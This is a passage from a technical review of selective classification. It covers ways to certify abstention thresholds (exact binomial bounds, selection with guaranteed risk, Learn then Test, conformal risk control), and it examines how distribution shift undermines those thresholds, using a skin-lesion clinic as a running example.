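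Pugnana and Ruggieri (2023), in *A Model-Agnostic Heuristics for Selective Classification*, estimate the percentile without setting any data aside. Their method, SCROSS, splits the training data into five parts, trains a classifier on each combination of four, scores the part left out, and sets the threshold from the pooled scores. Pugnana and Ruggieri note that a user who already has a trained classifier can skip the final refit on all the data. But the five earlier fits are still necessary, and they require the training algorithm and labelled training data, which the clinic does not have. The clinic would not gain much from them anyway, because it can easily collect unlabelled scores. On a census dataset with a target coverage of 90%, SCROSS accepted 90.4% of cases, compared with 90.0% using an ordinary percentile from a validation set, and accuracy was almost the same.

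A maximum selective risk suits a clinic that is accountable for the diagnoses it releases, or a buyer who must meet an error rate set by a contract or regulator. This target requires labelled photographs and is the hardest of the three to meet reliably.

### Why the observed error rate is too optimistic

The obvious method is to try every threshold on the calibration set and take the lowest one whose observed error rate is within the target. Suppose the target is 5%, and a threshold with a true error rate of 6% accepts 300 photographs. It still passes if the classifier gets no more than 15 of the 300 wrong, which happens about 28% of the time.

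Trying many thresholds makes this worse, because the clinic picks the one with the highest coverage among those that pass, and some pass by luck. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the general formula. If each of $N$ independent tests has a probability $\delta$ of wrongly passing, the probability that at least one does is $1 - (1-\delta)^N$, or 64% for twenty tests with $\delta = 5\%$. Neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same photographs, so their tests are far from independent and the actual probability is lower.

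Choosing the threshold that meets a target accuracy on the calibration set can overfit, especially when the set is small. The NIPS reviews of *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) include two requests to compare the paper's method with this simpler one, and one reviewer expected little overfitting with 5,000 examples. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) later tested the simpler method on an ImageNet classifier, using 1,000 labelled images and a target of 90% accuracy. Over 100 resamplings, accuracy came out just below 90%.

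So the method can come close to the target on average, at least for a score that ranks well. But if the average is almost exactly on target, many individual calibration sets must give a threshold that misses it. The clinic has only one calibration set and will not know whether its threshold misses the target.

### Exact binomial bounds

A safer method replaces the observed error rate with an upper bound on the true one. Fix a threshold before looking at any labels, and suppose it accepts $m$ calibration photographs, of which $k$ are wrong. The exact upper bound, often called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the value $b$ that solves

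$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j}\, b^{\,j} (1-b)^{m-j} = \delta.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer errors if the true error rate is $b$. If the true rate were above $b$, that probability would be less than $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, a clinic that repeated the whole procedure many times with new photographs would get a bound below the true rate at most 5% of the time.

With no errors, the equation reduces to $b = 1 - \delta^{1/m}$. If all 300 accepted photographs are right, the 95% upper bound is about 1.0%. If 6 are wrong, the observed error rate is 2% and the bound is about 3.9%. Hoeffding's inequality, a common general-purpose formula, gives 9.1% for the same data, so the exact calculation is worth the small effort.

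Certifying a 5% error rate at 95% confidence requires at least 59 accepted photographs if none is misclassified, 93 if one is, and 336 if ten are. Ten errors in 336 is an observed rate of 3.0%. With 1,000 accepted photographs, up to 38 errors are allowed, or 3.8%. The observed rate must therefore be well below the target, but the necessary margin shrinks as the calibration set grows.

These figures hold for a single threshold chosen in advance. Searching among several thresholds requires stronger evidence for each one, and how much stronger depends on the search method. The table shows how many accepted photographs, all classified correctly, a threshold needs under each of four methods for an overall confidence of 95%.

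| Method | $\delta$ for each test | Target 5% | Target 2% | Target 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, or thresholds in a fixed order | 0.05 | 59 | 149 | 299 |
| Binary search in ten steps | 0.005 | 104 | 263 | 528 |
| 100 thresholds, equal shares | 0.0005 | 149 | 377 | 757 |
| 315 rules, equal shares | 0.00016 | 171 | 434 | 871 |

### Selection with guaranteed risk

The binary search is the method of Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 paper, which they call selection with guaranteed risk. It takes a finished classifier, any confidence score, $m$ labelled examples, a target risk and an allowed failure probability $\delta$, and works as follows:

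1. Sort the labelled examples by score.
2. Put the threshold at the middle score, so that the upper half is accepted, and count the errors there.
3. Compute the exact binomial bound from that count, using $\delta / \lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ instead of $\delta$.
4. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold to halfway through the range still in question. Otherwise, raise it to halfway.
5. Repeat for $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ steps, then return the threshold and its bound.

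The search halves the range each time, so 1,000 examples need ten steps. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of steps keeps the total probability of a false bound at most $\delta$. This is the Bonferroni correction, which works because the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances.

The table shows the first four steps of an invented run with 1,000 labelled photographs, a target of 5% and $\delta = 0.05$, so each step uses 0.005.

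| Step | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 4 | 0.8% | 2.5% | Accept more |
| 2 | 750 | 21 | 2.8% | 4.7% | Accept more |
| 3 | 875 | 41 | 4.7% | 6.8% | Accept fewer |
| 4 | 812 | 28 | 3.4% | 5.5% | Accept fewer |

The obvious method would have stopped at the third threshold, since 4.7% is below the target. The search instead continues among thresholds that accept between 750 and 812 photographs.

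The published algorithm returns the last threshold it tried, which may have failed, so the clinic should instead keep the last one that passed. The proof also assumes that each threshold was fixed in advance, although the search picks later thresholds based on the errors found at earlier ones. The clinic can avoid this problem by listing the candidate thresholds before anyone looks at the labels.

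The best-known result, from Geifman and El-Yaniv, is now mainly of historical interest. They applied the method to ResNet-50 with about 25,000 labelled ImageNet images, a target error of 2% and a confidence of 99.9%. When a prediction counted as correct if the true class was among the network's top five, the rule accepted 59.4% of the test images, and 1.9% of those were wrong. They called this level of guaranteed error unprecedented. When only the top class counted, coverage at the same target was 25.9%. The more recent ViT-L/16-384 reached 2% top-class error at more than twice that coverage, but without a guarantee.

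With so many labels, the guarantee reduced coverage only slightly. For a 5% target error rate on the top class, the threshold had an observed error rate of 4.6% on the images used to set it, so the obvious method could have gained only a little coverage.

### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of threshold as a set of hypothesis tests. The user first lists the candidate thresholds. For each one, the hypothesis to disprove is that its selective risk exceeds the target $\alpha$. The evidence against it is the probability of seeing so few errors among the $m$ accepted examples if the risk were exactly $\alpha$,

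$$p = P\big(\text{Binomial}(m, \alpha) \le k\big).$$

A threshold passes when this p-value is small enough, or equivalently, when the exact upper bound on its selective risk is at most $\alpha$. The method guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set, every passing threshold has a true selective risk of at most $\alpha$. The clinic can then use the passing threshold with the highest coverage.

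Giving each of $N$ thresholds an equal share, $\delta/N$, is valid but conservative. The alternative is to test them in a fixed order, usually from strict to loose, each at the full $\delta$, and stop at the first failure. This needs no further correction because the procedure can return an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

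The order in which thresholds are tested must be chosen without looking at the calibration labels. For selective classification, the strictest threshold is a bad place to start. A threshold that accepts 20 photographs cannot pass at a 5% target even if all 20 are classified correctly, so the procedure would stop there and return nothing. The clinic should start with a threshold that it expects to accept a few hundred photographs. In their ImageNet experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images.

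A cluster of confident mistakes can also stop the procedure early, even if looser thresholds would have met the target. *Learn then Test* therefore allows several starting points, with $\delta$ divided among them. If $\delta$ is 0.05, a clinic that uses five starting thresholds tests each at 0.01.

### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) instead guarantees a limit on the expected loss on the next input, averaged over all the calibration sets the clinic might have drawn. Some of those sets can give a threshold whose risk is above the target, as long as others make up for it. In one experiment on marking tumours in images, with a target of 10%, the risk averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Some of that spread comes from the limited test sets, but a large share of the splits must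 have ended above 10%.

The guarantee in *Learn then Test* is more useful to a single clinic that sets its threshold once, while a vendor that sets thresholds for hundreds of clinics might reasonably care about the average across them.

Conformal risk control also assumes that the loss on each input never rises as the rule gets stricter. The share of all photographs that are both accepted and wrong satisfies this, since a higher threshold can only remove accepted errors. The method then picks the lowest threshold at which

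$$\frac{\text{accepted errors} + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha,$$

where $n$ counts all the calibration photographs, accepted or not. With 1,000 photographs and a target of 2%, the clinic could allow 19 accepted errors. This is a sensible target for a clinic that thinks in terms of misdiagnoses per hundred patients. But at 70% coverage, 2% of all photographs is 2.9% of the accepted ones.

Selective risk divides by the number of accepted photographs, which changes with the threshold. Let $S$ be 1 for an accepted prediction and 0 for a rejected one, and let $E$ be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Then the selective risk is at most $\alpha$ exactly when the average of

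$$S\,(E - \alpha)$$

is at most zero, provided that the rule accepts anything at all. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) uses this form. At a target of 5%, each accepted error adds 0.95 and each accepted correct diagnosis subtracts 0.05, so nineteen correct diagnoses offset one error. Raising the threshold past a correct diagnosis takes away its contribution of −0.05 and raises the total. The loss therefore goes up for some photographs and down for others.

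Without the monotonicity assumption, conformal risk control can miss its target by almost any amount. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest replacing each input's loss with the worst value it takes at the same or any stricter threshold. This restores the guarantee but is useless for selective risk. Correct diagnoses would no longer offset errors, because their loss at the strictest threshold is zero, so a single accepted error would exceed the limit. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* applies the correction to the average loss instead. This avoids the problem, but the guarantee then holds only in the limit of a large calibration set.

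*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) proves that when the uncorrected method chooses among $m$ candidate thresholds using $n$ labels, its expected loss exceeds the target by at most an amount of order $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$. For 100 candidates, the limit on the excess is 0.056 with 1,000 labels and 0.018 with 10,000. A clinic with 1,000 labels and a 5% target could not guard against the excess by subtracting 5.6 points from the target, because the result would be negative. The paper also shows that some data produce an excess of this order.

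Angelopoulos's 2026 paper reports more encouraging results for typical data. It relates the excess to stability, which is how much the result changes when one example is added to or removed from the calibration set. The threshold is stable if the error rate crosses the target once and moves away, but unstable if the error rate stays near the target over a long stretch of the ranking. In the ImageNet experiment, the estimated excess was only 0.006, and lowering the target by that amount brought accuracy slightly above 90%. *Learn then Test* was much more conservative on the same data, and its coverage varied more. However, the correction estimates the excess by resampling the calibration set, and Angelopoulos leaves a proof for that estimate to future work.

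### What certification costs in coverage

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) measured how much coverage a certified threshold allows when labels are scarce. The classifier was a frozen ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with 92.92% test accuracy. Gogulapati compared five scores: MSP, entropy, the distance from an image's internal features to the centre of its predicted class, and two logistic regressions, one on MSP and entropy and the other on all three of those scores.

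For each score, Gogulapati took 21 candidate thresholds from a separate set of 1,000 images, then computed exact binomial bounds on calibration sets of 250, 500 and 1,000 images. Five scores, 21 thresholds and three calibration-set sizes make 315 rules, and the bounds hold for all of them together with 95% confidence. The table gives the percentage of the 10,000 test images that each chosen rule accepted. "None" means no threshold passed.

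| Score | 5% target, 250 labels | 500 | 1,000 | 10% target, 250 labels | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 70.8 | 80.4 | 84.8 | 88.6 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Entropy | 70.8 | 80.6 | 84.8 | 88.6 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Feature distance | None | None | 62.0 | 71.8 | 85.0 | 89.3 |
| MSP and entropy | 70.8 | 80.6 | 84.8 | 88.5 | 93.9 | 93.9 |
| All three | None | 67.7 | 80.6 | 88.3 | 93.8 | 93.8 |

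Accepting every prediction would have given an error rate of 7.1%, so the 10% target was not a real test. At the 5% target, more labels clearly helped. Adding the distance to the other two signals made the ranking worse, which reduced coverage most when labels were few. This distance was a simple one, so the result is not evidence against better scores such as Δ-KNN.

The rules were very conservative. With 1,000 labels and a 5% target, the entropy rule accepted 846 calibration images, 15 of which were misclassified. The bound on its error rate was 4.0%, whereas a single test at 95% confidence would have given 2.7%. Its error rate on the test images was only 2.05%. The looser threshold chosen for the 10% target also met the 5% target on the test images, with an error rate of 4.45%, and accepted 94% of images instead of 85%. But even a single test would have failed it at 5%, because 50 of the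 938 calibration images it accepted (5.3%) were misclassified. Certifying 315 rules therefore doesn't account for all nine points of lost coverage. The classifier also happened to make more mistakes on the calibration images (8.1%) than on the test images (7.1%).

The results with 250 labels were also partly luck. At this joint confidence level, a threshold can be certified only if the rule accepts at least 171 calibration images with no errors, or 220 with one. The MSP and entropy rules accepted about 71% of images, so they must have accepted roughly 177 calibration images with no errors. On the test set, about 0.6% of the most trusted 70% of predictions were wrong. At that rate, 177 accepted images would contain no errors only about one time in three, so a different set of 250 would probably have left these scores without a certified threshold as well.

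Despite its name, *ShiftGuard* tested only unshifted images from the same source as the calibration set. It used one dataset and one trained network, and the smaller calibration sets were subsets of the largest, so the three sizes are not independent experiments.

### Ties and reused labels

Tied scores affect the test as well as the coverage. When a language model gives the same stated confidence to 300 letters, the clinic has to count errors over the whole group, because no threshold can separate them. A binary search that counts by position in the sorted list could split the group and test a rule that the clinic cannot apply. The clinic could break ties by adding a small random number to every score before looking at the labels. This keeps the bounds valid and allows finer steps in coverage, but two letters with the same stated confidence may then be treated differently.

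Reusing labels is a more serious problem. If the clinic sets the threshold on the same photographs it used to choose the score, the error count tends to be too low and the bound no longer holds. The threshold therefore needs its own part of the calibration set.

Instead of splitting the set, one can count every combination as a separate test, as Gogulapati did. A clinic deciding between ten values of $p$ for the $p$-norm, with 20 thresholds each, would have 200 rules and use $\delta/200$ for each. It could then choose the best rule on the same photographs. With few labels, this can be better than splitting them. At a 5% target, 200 rules raise the minimum number of error-free accepted photographs needed from 59 to 162, which is a smaller loss than halving a set of several hundred. But the list of rules has to be complete before anyone looks at the labels, and it cannot include a score that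 was fitted to them.

Changing the target also reuses the data. A clinic that fails to certify a target of 3%, tries 4% and then settles for 5% has tested three hypotheses. If it has computed joint bounds for all its rules, as in *ShiftGuard*, it can compare them with any target afterwards without weakening the guarantee. Testing the rules in a fixed order does not allow this, because the point at which testing stops depends on the target.

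### When no threshold meets the target

When every candidate threshold fails, *Learn then Test* returns an empty list, and *ShiftGuard* reports the score as not certified and rejects everything. The selective risk of a rule that accepts nothing is undefined, and recording it as zero would make the worst score look like the best.

A threshold may fail certification because there are too few labels. A NIPS reviewer worked out that, with 500 examples and 99.9% confidence, Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound can never be lower than 1.8%, even if the classifier makes no errors. A clinic can do this calculation before labelling anything. Suppose it expects a true error rate of 3% at 70% coverage and wants to certify 5% with a single test. If it labels 480 photographs and the classifier accepts 336, the test allows at most ten errors, and the chance of passing is only slightly better than even. If it labels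 about 1,430 and the classifier accepts 1,000, the chance is about 94%.

The other possible cause is that the score ranks predictions poorly, as EfficientNet-V2-XL's original score did, and more labels cannot fix that. The clinic can usually tell which problem it has from the observed error rates. If they fall well below the target at some reasonable coverage and only the bounds are too high, more labels will help. If they never fall to the target, the clinic needs a better score or a better classifier.

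A certified threshold can also be impractical. If meeting the 5% target means referring half of the photographs and the dermatologist can review only 30%, the clinic has to find more reviewing time, accept a higher error rate or improve the score. If it lowers the threshold just to fit the workload, the 5% guarantee no longer holds.

### What the guarantee does not cover

The guarantee applies to the average over accepted predictions, not to each one. In *ShiftGuard*, accepting the 9,000 test images with the lowest entropy gave 281 errors, a rate of 3.1%. But 183 of the errors were among the 1,000 accepted images with the highest entropy, where the error rate was 18%. A dermatologist told that accepted diagnoses are at least 95% reliable should not assume this of a photograph that barely met the threshold.

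An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in one group of patients. If 90% of the accepted photographs have an error rate of 3% and the other 10% have a rate of 23%, the overall rate is 5%. The clinic can certify a group separately, but it needs enough labelled photographs from that group. For a 5% target, it needs at least 59 accepted photographs, even if the classifier makes no errors on them.

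The guarantee also does not determine the error rate that the clinic will see in a given month. If the true error rate is 4% and the clinic accepts 200 diagnoses a month, more than 5% of them will be wrong in nearly one month out of five.

Finally, all these bounds assume that the calibration photographs and the future ones are independent draws from the same population. The clinic violates this assumption from the start if it labels only lesions that went to biopsy. Its calibration set will then contain too many suspicious cases, and the bound will apply to biopsied patients rather than to everyone who walks in. Some methods adjust the guarantee when the data change in a known way, but the standard versions guarantee nothing if the patients, the camera or the mix of diseases changes after calibration.

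## How changed data break a threshold that was set correctly

A threshold that passes every test on the calibration set can still stop working when the clinic's photographs change. The kind of change determines whether the clinic notices.

Suppose the photographs fall into three bands by confidence score, and the threshold accepts only the high band. For each band, the table gives its share of all photographs and the classifier's error rate within that band. The first row describes the calibration data, and cases A and B describe two ways next year's photographs might differ.

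| | High band (accepted) | Middle band | Low band | Coverage | Selective risk | Error rate at full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 60%, 2% wrong | 25%, 12% wrong | 15%, 40% wrong | 60% | 2% | 10.2% |
| Case A | 35%, 2% wrong | 30%, 12% wrong | 35%, 40% wrong | 35% | 2% | 18.3% |
| Case B | 60%, 9% wrong | 25%, 12% wrong | 15%, 40% wrong | 60% | 9% | 14.4% |

Case A might happen if more of the photographs were blurred and the classifier gave them low scores. For every 1,000 photographs, the dermatologist would review 650 instead of 400, but wrong diagnoses released would fall from 12 to 7. Case B might happen if a new camera changed the colours so that some melanomas looked harmless. The dermatologist would still review 400 photographs, but wrong diagnoses released would rise from 12 to 54.

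The clinic can measure coverage without labels, so it would notice case A within days. It would discover case B only by checking some of the accepted diagnoses. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) computes a bound that coverage should satisfy on unchanged data and treats a violation as a sign of shift. This method would detect case A but miss case B. The classifier's overall error rate is also a poor guide, because it rises more in case A, where the rule still works.

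Moving the threshold would not repair case B either. The three bands are still in the right order, but even the high band has an error rate of 9%. To get back to 2%, the clinic would need a score that separates right from wrong predictions within that band.

Case B can arise even under covariate shift in the strict sense. Suppose that, at calibration, common lesions with a 1% error rate make up 90% of the high band and rarer lesions with an 11% error rate make up the rest, for an average of 2%. If the rarer lesions come to make up 80% of the band, the average rises to 9%, although the chance of an error on any given photograph has not changed. The score causes the problem by giving both kinds of lesion the same confidence. If it equalled the true probability of a correct diagnosis for each photograph, every diagnosis accepted at the threshold $t$ would have at least probability $t$ of being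 correct, and covariate shift could not push selective risk above $1 - t$.

Selective risk can exceed its target even when the error rate in every band stays the same. If the clinic had aimed for a selective risk of 5%, it could have accepted the middle band as well, with 85% coverage and a risk of 4.9% at calibration. With the band shares of case A, the same threshold gives 65% coverage, and the risk rises to 6.6% because there are fewer easy cases to offset the harder ones.

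### A change in class proportions

A shift in class proportions can make one kind of prediction unreliable even when the classifier performs as well as before on each class. Suppose that, among the photographs the rule accepts, the classifier recognises 90% of melanomas (its sensitivity) and 95% of harmless lesions (its specificity), and that the rule accepts the same share of both classes. The table shows the results for 2,000 accepted photographs at a referral clinic, where half of the lesions are melanomas, and for 2,000 at a screening service, where one in twenty is.

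| | Half are melanomas | One in twenty is a melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas correctly flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Harmless lesions wrongly flagged | 50 | 95 |
| Melanomas missed | 100 | 10 |
| Share of melanoma predictions that are wrong | 5% | 51% |
| Selective risk over all accepted predictions | 7.5% | 5.3% |

At the screening service, more than half of the accepted melanoma diagnoses are wrong, yet the overall selective risk is lower than at the referral clinic. A clinic that tracked only the overall figure would think the rule had improved. Clinics need to check each predicted class separately, especially if they calibrated the threshold on biopsied lesions and then applied it to everyone.

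A hospital example shows how large the effect can be, although the model cannot abstain. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that flags neurological intensive-care patients at risk of dying in hospital. On a second patient database, with the threshold unchanged, sensitivity was 72.8% and specificity 73.9%, but 69.7% of the flagged patients survived. These figures imply that about 13% of all the patients died. If half had died, with the same sensitivity and specificity, only 26% of the flagged patients would have survived.

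It is also optimistic to assume that a rejection rule accepts both classes at the same rate. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* compared 18 methods on seven two-class datasets in which the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the cases. At a target coverage of 70%, the rarer class's share of accepted cases was less than half its share of all cases for 11 of the methods. If that class became more common, such a rule would probably reject more cases, lowering the clinic's coverage as well.

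### ResNet-50 on altered ImageNet photographs

Changed data can also affect the ranking. Cattelan and Silva provide the most favourable evidence on this, having tested their scores on two altered versions of ImageNet. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption to the original validation images, each at five levels of severity. ImageNetV2 is a set of new photographs collected by repeating the original procedure.

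The scores were not retuned on the altered images, and the ImageNet-C test excluded corrupted copies of the tuning images. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 80.8% on clean images to 67.8%, 58.9%, 49.8%, 37.9% and 26.5% at the five corruption levels, from mildest to most severe.

Cattelan and Silva then measured how much coverage the network could keep if rejection had to bring its accuracy back to 80.8%. The table gives the results for ImageNetV2 and for the second corruption level. The last column gives the highest coverage a perfect ranking could reach, which is the accuracy on the altered images divided by 80.8%.

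| Test images | Accuracy at full coverage | MSP | MSP, temperature tuned for AURC | Maximum logit after centring and $p$-norm | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 69.8% | 76.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% | 86.3% |
| ImageNet-C, level 2 | 58.9% | 52.3% | 55.9% | 58.6% | 72.9% |

The $p$-norm, tuned on clean images, still gave about six points more coverage than MSP at the second corruption level. At the worst level, even a perfect ranking could keep only 33% of the predictions, so most of the lost coverage there comes from the classifier's mistakes, and no choice of score could recover it.

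With the $p$-norm score, all 84 networks ranked their errors worse on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. However, the networks' NAURC values on the two datasets were almost linearly related, with a correlation of 0.983, so a network that ranked its errors well relative to the others on ImageNet also did so on ImageNetV2.

Cattelan and Silva attribute the decline to the drop in accuracy. On clean images, less accurate networks already tend to have a higher NAURC. When they plotted NAURC against accuracy for all the networks on ImageNetV2, and for six of them on ImageNet-C, the results followed much the same trend. If they are right, a network whose accuracy falls from 81% to 70% ranks its errors about as well as a network with 70% accuracy on clean images. Cattelan and Silva call the decline significant in the full paper but slight in a workshop version, *On selective classification under distribution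 shift*.

The claim describes a trend across networks, with results averaged over 15 corruptions. One kind of corruption could ruin the ranking without showing in the average, and a clinic with a new camera faces one particular change. The accuracy explanation also helps the clinic little in practice, because its classifier would be less accurate and its ranking worse, whatever the cause.

### Evidence from tissue slides and satellite images

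Rabanser and Papernot are more pessimistic. They sheared, rotated and shifted the points of "two moons", an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents. They also tested CIFAR-10-C, which contains corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset whose training and test tissue images come from different hospitals. The more the data changed, the further the accuracy of the accepted predictions fell below what a perfect ranking would have achieved. They concluded that abstention no longer isolated the easy inputs.

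The bound on the gap limits the effect of a shift by the largest difference, over a chosen family of functions, between a function's average on the training data and its average on the test data. A larger shift therefore allows a wider gap, although the actual gap may be much smaller than the bound.

The results are compatible with Cattelan and Silva's, because the distance to a perfect ranking depends strongly on accuracy. For a classifier with accuracy $a$, integrating the ideal curve described earlier gives a perfect ranking an AURC of $1 - a + a\ln a$, compared with $1-a$ for a random one. The difference is

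$$-a \ln a,$$

or 0.049 at 95% accuracy and 0.250 at 70%. A score with exactly the same NAURC in both situations would thus be five times as far from perfect, in absolute terms, after the drop in accuracy. A widening gap alone cannot show that the score has become worse at picking out errors.

The same arithmetic helps in judging *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of satellite and aerial images by Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026). They trained a simple linear classifier on the output of each of 16 image encoders (embedding models). Eight encoders had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven had learned from ordinary photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. The researchers added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to four datasets at five levels of severity and measured how rejecting the least confident 10% of predictions affected accuracy.

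The gain shrank to zero as the corruption increased. For a few encoders it fell slightly below zero, which means the rejected predictions were more accurate than the accepted ones. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that confidence-based rejection cannot avoid errors the classifier makes confidently.

Part of the shrinkage was inevitable. If every rejected prediction were wrong, rejecting 10% would raise accuracy from $a$ to $a/0.9$, a gain of $a/9$. A classifier with 84% accuracy can therefore gain at most 9.3 points, and one with 15% accuracy at most 1.7. The table compares this limit with the study's excess AURC (the AURC minus that of a perfect ranking). The last column is the excess divided by $-a\ln a$, which estimates NAURC only roughly because it uses averages over all the encoders and datasets.

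| Images | Average accuracy | Largest possible gain from rejecting 10% | Excess AURC | Approximate NAURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 9.3 points | 0.038 | 0.26 |
| Motion blur, level 5 | 47% | 5.2 points | 0.148 | 0.42 |
| Cloud, level 3 | 34% | 3.8 points | 0.187 | 0.51 |
| Cloud, level 5 | 15% | 1.7 points | 0.201 | 0.71 |

The ranking deteriorated even after this correction. Under the heaviest cloud it was closer to random than to perfect, so lower accuracy only partly explains why the gain vanished. The ImageNet trend might still hold here, since it also predicts a poorer ranking at lower accuracy, but no one has tested whether it predicts a NAURC as high as 0.7. The study's conditions were also harsher. The heaviest cloud lowered the encoders' accuracy by 69 points, compared with about 11 points for ResNet-50 on ImageNetV2.

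The satellite study gives stronger evidence about the level of the scores, on which a fixed threshold depends. On clean images, encoders trained on satellite images and those trained on ordinary photographs had nearly the same accuracy and calibration. With cloud at level 3, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.40 for the satellite group and 0.24 for the photograph group, mostly from overconfidence. Yet the groups differed only slightly in accuracy across the corruptions. Two classifiers with similar accuracy can therefore need very different thresholds on the same changed images.

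Calibrating on clean data did not prevent the overconfidence. A temperature fitted on 400 clean images left the gap at 0.40 for the satellite group and raised it from 0.24 to 0.25 for the other group. A buyer also could not have picked the safest encoder in advance. The encoders' ranking by calibration error on clean images had almost no relation to their ranking under level 3 cloud (a rank correlation of 0.07), while their ranking by accuracy changed less (0.39).

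Lehmann and colleagues suggest a mechanism that would produce case B. When the images were corrupted, the features of the satellite-trained encoders changed less than those of the other group, with an average similarity to the clean features of 0.82 compared with 0.61. If the features hardly change, neither does the confidence computed from them, even when the corruption has destroyed the information that the classifier needs. For the satellite-trained encoders, about 14% of the test images had an above-average change in features and a wrong prediction with confidence above 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted these errors. For the other group, the figure was 6%.

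The evidence for this mechanism is correlational. The features of one satellite-trained encoder, Panopticon, changed little, yet it was the least overconfident of all. The two groups also differed in architecture and size, and the corruptions were synthetic. Lehmann and colleagues never fine-tuned the encoders, so a network trained end to end on lesion photographs might behave differently.

### Benchmarks that choose a new threshold

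Risk-coverage curves and restored-accuracy figures require correct labels for the changed data, which is a bigger problem for a clinic than for a researcher comparing scores. Cattelan and Silva found that ResNet-50 could keep 58.6% of its predictions at the second corruption level by using the correct labels of the corrupted images to find the point in the ranking at which accuracy reached 80.8%. A clinic with a new camera has the old threshold but, at first, no labelled photographs from the new camera.

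Suppose the new camera raises all the scores without changing their order, so the middle band now also passes the threshold. The risk-coverage curve stays the same, so a benchmark would show no loss. But the clinic's coverage rises from 60% to 85%, and its selective risk rises from 2% to 4.9%. The clinic might welcome the change because the dermatologist has fewer photographs to review.

Papers commonly evaluate confidence scores on shifted data without fixing a threshold in advance. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) reports the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) and the largest coverage possible at a chosen risk, both of which require the test labels. Liang and colleagues define coverage and selective risk on the shifted data, as a user would want, but a curve over all thresholds doesn't show where the user's old threshold would fall on it. Heng and Soh's AURC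 figures on sketches and corrupted images have the same limitation. Such results show the best a score could do on the new data, so a poor result is enough to rule the score out, but a good result doesn't show how a threshold carried over from the old data will perform.

Fixing the coverage is less demanding because it needs no labels. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports accuracy at fixed coverage for images of the digestive tract. With a random split into training and test images, the most confident 25% of predictions were all correct. When the test images differed in resolution, accuracy at the same coverage fell to 85.2%, still above the 68.3% without rejection.

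Most of that gain came from normal images. Among the accepted predictions, specificity was 98.5% but sensitivity was only 61.1%, so the rule released a "normal" result for nearly two in five of the abnormal images it accepted. A clinic that looked only at the 85.2% figure would not see the low sensitivity.

### Thresholds carried over from old data

Fewer studies set a threshold on one kind of data and apply it unchanged to another. The effects they report range from mild to severe, and most of the studies concern tasks other than image classification.

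*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports a result close to case A. A model answered questions about videos after seeing either 18 frames or only 6. A threshold chosen for a 10% error rate in one condition gave a similar error rate in the other, although coverage differed (63.7% versus 53.7%). At a looser setting, the model answered 87.7% of the questions with 18 frames and 78.7% with 6, with error rates of 17.9% and 18.2%. With about 250 answers in each condition, the difference in error rates is far too small to distinguish from chance. The paper describes this outcome less favorably, because removing two thirds of the frames lowered coverage by only nine points.

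Thresholds also transferred fairly well in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), which studies long factual texts written by language models. The paper set thresholds on one collection of prompts, LongFact, and applied them to another, FactScore. The error rate was higher than on LongFact but stayed broadly near the target, especially for strict targets. Both collections test factual writing, though. The results are also averages over several models, so the error rate could have been above the target for some models and below it for others.

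*How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (2023) tested regression models that predict a number with an interval around it and abstain on unfamiliar inputs. On one synthetic dataset, the share of accepted predictions fell from about 95% to 54% when the data shifted, and the intervals on the accepted inputs remained reliable. This is the same behaviour as in case A. On six real-world datasets, the same method often accepted inputs on which its intervals were too narrow. A rule that used only the model's predicted variance barely helped even on the synthetic data. Success on artificial shifts is therefore weak evidence that a threshold will still work when a clinic changes its camera or its patients.

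*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tests certified thresholds more directly. It certified several abstention rules for two language models at an error rate of 10%, allowing a 10% chance of failure, and then applied them in nine shifted environments. A rule based on conformal prediction sets answered the most inputs, 53.6% with one model and 73.8% with the other, but 24.5% and 12.1% of those answers were wrong. The rule exceeded the 10% limit in 14 tests with the first model and 9 with the second. Shift is only part of the reason, because the guarantee for such sets covers how often they contain the right answer, not the error rate of accepted answers. A learned score that included signals about the format and consistency of the answers still exceeded the limit in 8 tests with the first model and 3 with the second.

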